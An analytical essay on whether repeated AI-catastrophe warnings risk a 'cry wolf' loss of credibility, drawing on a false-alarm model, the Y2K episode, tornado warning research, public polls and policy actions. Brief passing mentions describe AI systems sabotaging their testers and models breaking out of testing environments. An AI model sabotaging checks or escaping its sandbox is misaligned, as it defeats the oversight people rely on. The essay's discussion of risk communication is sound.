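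Suppose that L is 100, C is 1, R is 0.9 and V is 50. If false alarms don't reduce trust, any warning with a probability above about 1.1% is worth giving. A 2% warning is worth giving only if each false alarm reduces response by less than about 1.8%. For a 10% warning, the limit is about 20%. The table gives the lowest probability at which a warning is worth giving, and its last column repeats the calculation for a future in which later warnings matter ten times as much.

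| Fall in response after a false alarm (d) | Lowest probability worth a warning, V = 50 | Lowest probability worth a warning, V = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 51% |

People who fear AI disagree largely about how valuable their credibility will be later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that the warnings of 2023 would use up trust that the world would need more in the 2030s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clearer moment to warn will ever come, and if it won't, there is little reason to save credibility for later.

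Even where false alarms reduce trust, waiting for more certainty does not always help much. In a more detailed model, Roulston and Smith assumed that people comply less as the false-alarm ratio rises. For a harm 100 times as costly as the precaution, the best threshold for warning rose from a 1% chance to about 30% in the most favourable case, which cut expected costs by more than half. That case required mildly impatient listeners and a forecaster who was often highly confident. Where confident forecasts were rare and listeners very impatient, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%, because forecasts hardly ever reached it. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe look more like the second case, since no established method could justify near-certainty in advance.

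Concern about credibility can also make warnings less honest. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models a public agency that must persuade people to act today and also keep their trust for the next threat. The agency's best strategy was to play threats down when its reputation was poor, report them honestly when it was middling, and sometimes exaggerate them when it was good.

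### Warnings with numbers and conditions

The most practical reply to the cry-wolf argument is to word warnings so that a false alarm reduces trust by less, which in the model means a smaller d. A calibrated warning gives a probability, and over many such warnings the harm occurs about as often as stated. It can also be conditional, as the warning in SB 1047 was. With invented figures, a calibrated and conditional version of the claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade might read: "If companies let AI systems design their successors without outside checks, we see about a 5% chance that people lose control of one within three years of that point. We will update this figure every six months, and we will lower it if independent testers learn to detect sabotage reliably." The three years begin only when the condition is met, so uneventful years before then do not count against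 the warning. If those three years pass safely, the warning was a false alarm, but it put the chance of harm at only 5%.

Roulston and Smith favour probabilities for a different reason. A probability lets each listener decide how much a precaution is worth, whereas a forecaster who simply says "act now" has made that decision for them without saying so. In the laboratory, Bolton and Katok (2018) found in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* that flat advice to take unusual action was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than a stated probability.

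Critics of this approach object that careful language doesn't move people to act. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse advised AI safety advocates to stress their uncertainty and to explain that the rules they propose guard against a possibility. A commenter replied that hedged statements never produce urgent political action, and that only technical experts would hold overconfidence against anyone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, and that people who present the danger as an obvious, serious threat are more likely to find others taking it seriously. The World Economic Forum (2021) would even bar people who give warnings from using "could", "might" and "maybe".

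Warners can still use numbers. The World Economic Forum also advises them to give probabilities and update them as information comes in, and a person can say "one in ten" without sounding ashamed. Being calibrated also means not understating the risk. The blog post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of building technology that humanity might not survive within a decade would justify precautions. Soares thinks such arguments do a lot of damage, because hardly anyone who has studied the subject believes the risk is that small. If advocates privately put it at 50%, saying "even 1%" may win an argument, but it misleads people about what the advocates believe.

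Listeners also round probabilities off, which is a harder problem. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* cites Nate Silver's 29% chance of Donald Trump winning the 2016 election, which most people took to mean that he would lose. People also round warnings up. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy shouts only that there is a 5% chance, and the villagers still call him an alarmist when no wolf appears. Within days, people were repeating Hubinger's 10% without its conditions. People also don't seem to weigh errors as Grace's sum requires. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, concluded that participants in their experiment mostly did not distinguish false alarms from missed events. Giving a number cannot prevent any of this, but an honest warner can point to it afterwards. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near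 Miss Considerations*, advises officials to explain a false alarm once it is over, because people who understand why it happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning.

Stating a warning as a probability can also make it too hard to refute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can announce that they were "90 percent right". He contrasts them with the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war and lost credibility as the years passed. Jones adds that the current figures of 10%, 20% or 30% are suspiciously round and come without evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply by the AI company Mechanize to Yudkowsky and Soares's book,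 says that the book presents no theory that data could prove wrong.

Mueller is right that one safe decade can hardly refute a 10% forecast of catastrophe. The remedy is to make more dated forecasts about events that would come before the catastrophe, which people can check in the meantime. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested instead that advocates make fewer and less specific forecasts, to reduce their exposure to the charge of crying wolf. This would protect them by making it harder to tell whether they deserve the charge.

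### The millennium bug

Warnings are harder to score when people act on them. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Organisations around the world spent around $300 billion repairing their software, according to the magazine Down To Earth. The new year brought only minor problems, and the millennium bug, or Y2K, became a joke. *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke* (Uenuma, 2019) credits the people behind the scenes who had taken it seriously.

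The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Russia and South Korea did little to prepare for the millennium bug and suffered no great harm. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* answers that suppliers sent software patches everywhere, so repairs made by others also protected those who had done little. Some of the bugs that were missed were serious. A writer in Gulf Times who had worked on the repairs describes a medical program that ran perfectly for a decade but miscalculated from January 2000, so that women at high risk were wrongly told they needed no further tests.

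Some dispute that the repairs were worth the money. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* dismisses claims of success as rationalisation after the event. The economist John Quiggin, who correctly predicted few critical failures, notes in *Y2K* that researchers published almost no serious, peer-reviewed work on how bad the problem was or whether cheaper responses would have been enough. The bug was real, but nobody knows how much of the $300 billion was necessary.

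A quiet New Year's Day was therefore weak evidence about the warning, because people would have seen much the same thing whether the danger was small or the repairs had worked. Telling the two apart requires looking at the faults programmers found beforehand and at what happened to systems nobody fixed. If listeners don't look, the author loses as much trust after a successful warning as after a mistaken one. In the model above, a 10% warning can then withstand a fall in response of only about 18%, down from about 20%.

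This defence applies to few of the AI warnings so far. It may apply to the warning about Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic gave defenders time to repair flaws before the model went on general sale, and every attack those repairs prevented makes the warning look more exaggerated. No company paused after the 2023 pause letter, so its supporters cannot explain the uneventful years that followed by saying that people listened.

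## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The model above depends heavily on d, the fraction by which response falls after a false alarm. Nobody appears to have measured d for AI warnings. Psychologists and disaster researchers have studied false alarms about other dangers for four decades, but their findings disagree.

### Laboratory experiments

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, published the founding work on false alarms as a book in 1984. He threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the threat. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. This supports the cry-wolf argument's third premise, but only the part about trust. People can trust an alarm less and still act on it, especially if acting is easy.

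Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington measured actions as well as trust. In their experiment, described in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 psychology students played the role of a company that salts roads before a freeze. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students got advice from a decision aid. Of its recommendations to salt, 64% (29 of 45) were false alarms at the normal setting and 68% (38 of 56) at a more cautious one.

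Students who saw the nine extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less, though LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. The cautious advice was still well worth following, because salting all 56 times would have cost $56,000 and avoided $90,000 in penalties. So the students were partly ignoring good advice that, unlike the boy's cries of wolf, was honest.

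The experiment also tested adding the probability of freezing to the forecast as a remedy. This improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. It is the best evidence that people who warn about AI should give probabilities. But the students' probabilities came from real forecasts for two cities in Washington State, and the students could check them by watching how often it froze, which nobody can do for a 10% chance of extinction.

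Missed events also change how people behave. Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues ran an online experiment, which Nautilus also describes, in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts that predicted a normal season. If the same holds for AI, experts who call it safe also risk their credibility and could lose much of it after one serious accident. However, losing points in an online game is a mild penalty, and ten rounds take far less time than ten real seasons.

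### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Roughly three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a natural place to look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. They used a regression to estimate the effect of the ratio while holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

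Simmons and Sutter's finding is the most worrying in the field because it concerns deaths rather than opinions. But they inferred from the casualties that people had taken shelter less often, without observing what anyone did when the sirens sounded. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression did not capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and interviewed 804 people about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to act. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

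Yet residents had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. Residents' impressions did not predict whether they took action, and the actual false alarm ratio did not reliably predict their impressions. If false alarms make people complacent by teaching them that warnings are usually wrong, we would expect the people who became complacent to have noticed that false alarms were common. They may have learned this without being able to put a number on it. Most of the interviews also followed a real tornado, which may have made earlier false alarms seem rarer.

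The study's more serious weakness is that everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews cover at most 17 different ratios, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the people sampled took part, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented among them. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the finding.

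Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier study, residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People were more likely to take shelter if they believed false alarms were more common, but also if they believed the warnings were more accurate. This may be because people who pay close attention to the weather gave both answers. The sample is about five times as large as Trainor's, but it covers one region where tornado warnings are familiar, and people may exaggerate their caution to researchers.

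Research on hurricanes also gives little support to the fable. In a 1998 paper, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how people responded to repeated hurricane evacuation orders. Trainor and colleagues cite them among several researchers who found that false alarms did not significantly affect whether people took protective action in later disasters. One reason may be that a hurricane that misses one town often hits another, so people who evacuated the first town can see on the news that the danger was real.

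Forecasters still worry about the effect. Before Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States in 2012, a resident told reporters that people might "tune out because of all the false alarms before". According to Mackie, the National Weather Service was so concerned about such scepticism that it told residents who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

Together, these studies suggest that false alarms sometimes make people respond less, but seldom make them stop responding. Even in the studies that found an effect, many people kept taking precautions in response to warnings that were wrong most of the time.

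### Would the same happen with AI?

A tornado warning covers a small area, comes from one official source and proves right or wrong within hours. AI warnings cover the whole world and come from company heads, academics and campaigners who contradict one another, and some may not be proved right or wrong for decades. People who lose faith in one AI researcher can listen to another, whereas those who lose faith in the National Weather Service have no better source. A failed forecast by a fringe group might therefore do little harm to a respected scientist's credibility, unless people lump all AI warnings together.

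People also respond to the two kinds of warning differently. Someone who hears a tornado siren can go to the basement, and loses half an hour if the alarm is false. People can't shelter from a superintelligence, so responding to an AI warning mostly means supporting laws, voting for candidates or, for a few people, changing how a company works. These responses take more effort and time, and other people share the benefit. None of the hazard studies measured responses like these.

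Finally, tornadoes are familiar to the people warned about them, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, is a closer comparison in this respect because it lies below a dam that has never failed. In July 2020 loudspeakers mistakenly announced that the dam had failed and told everyone to evacuate. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Nautilus quotes a resident who fled the first time but says she would now wait to find out if the alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody was joining him. Yet the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared. JungKyu Rhys Lim, one of the researchers who found no effect for tornadoes, thinks responses to familiar tornado alarms may be a poor guide to how people would respond to an unprecedented dam failure.

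People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning that should not have been given, and some of them spoke of lies. For AI, the second group would include people who think the companies' warnings are advertising. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan, most respondents counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level, even without a flood. If people judge AI warnings in the same way, incidents such as models breaking out of testing environments might count in the warners' favour even if no disaster follows.

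Some weather warnings are ambiguous too. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes an undoubtedly extreme storm that produced a wave of around 10 metres at one buoy. But the damage on shore depended on the tide and the shape of the coast and seabed, so small differences could leave one place flooded and another nearly untouched. People who saw little damage might well conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated.

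Recent work has not filled the largest gap in the evidence, which is how warnings affect people over time. Chiantera (2026) reviewed 17 studies of cybersecurity warnings, which resemble AI warnings in that the threat is technical and hard to see. Most measured immediate responses such as clicks and choices, and none tested whether the effects lasted or carried over to new situations. The cry-wolf argument about AI is about how people will respond years after a warning, possibly to a different person's warning about a different system.

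### What polls show about AI

If early warnings had already made the public stop believing them, concern about extinction should have fallen since 2023. It did fall at first, but it had mostly recovered by June 2025. In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% again by June (YouGov, 2025).

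The fall to 37% is the best sign of a cry-wolf effect in the polls. As Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared, concern fell during two years in which AI companies released many models and none caused a catastrophe. It then rose by six points, but the June survey had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is only slightly more than chance could produce. The safest reading is that concern dipped and then at least stopped falling.

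YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same uneventful years, so false alarms alone cannot explain why only liberals became more concerned. Party loyalty may matter more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from later that month, found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

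Other September polls found high concern after the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure is not comparable with YouGov's series, because AI that "could potentially threaten" survival is a milder prospect than AI that ends the human race.

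In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom are among the best-known people warning about AI. Unlike the villagers in the fable, many Americans fear the danger even though they distrust the people raising the alarm, perhaps because they distrust the companies for building AI. That distrust may still matter if the companies are the first to notice a danger and ask people to take their word for it.

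British opinion has moved in the same direction. When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% in 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction risk (YouGov, 2023). They were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime, so the warnings may have changed which causes people thought of without making extinction seem closer. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The headline of a later YouGov article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, suggests that worry was still growing after the warnings of September 2026.

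General unease about AI in the United States, on the other hand, has levelled off since 2023. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Later warnings may have had no effect, or growing fatigue may have cancelled out growing alarm.

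All these polls are hard to interpret because AI itself changed over the same period. Between 2023 and 2026, people saw chatbots spread into daily life and heard that Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of security flaws. Without the warnings, concern might have risen even further, or it might have fallen. We can't tell which from the polls, because there was no comparable country where people weren't warned.

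Polls also measure belief, not action. A person can tick "somewhat concerned" and never think about it again. Some of the concern may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% of Americans said they were concerned.

Researchers could test this better by showing one group a series of AI warnings over several months, each followed by news that nothing had happened, and showing another group unrelated news. They could then give both groups the same new warning and measure how many people in each sign a petition, donate money or write to a legislator. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

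### What policymakers have done

Officials' reactions matter more to the cry-wolf argument than the public's, because officials can stop a dangerous model. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

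These actions show that the government still listens to some warnings about AI, but not that officials believe AI could kill everyone. Governments generally use export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, and the June measures came two months after Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do to computer security. Officials may have been responding to that demonstration, and might have done the same if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

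Congress has been slower. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. One, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That pace would alarm anyone who expects a catastrophe by 2030, but Congress is slow on many subjects its members take seriously.

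Some people also dismiss the warnings openly, such as the Pentagon official who called the September warnings a doom loop. Politicians who dismiss the danger can hardly claim that voters want them to leave AI alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That included majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, even though Republicans may be less worried than Democrats about AI's risks.
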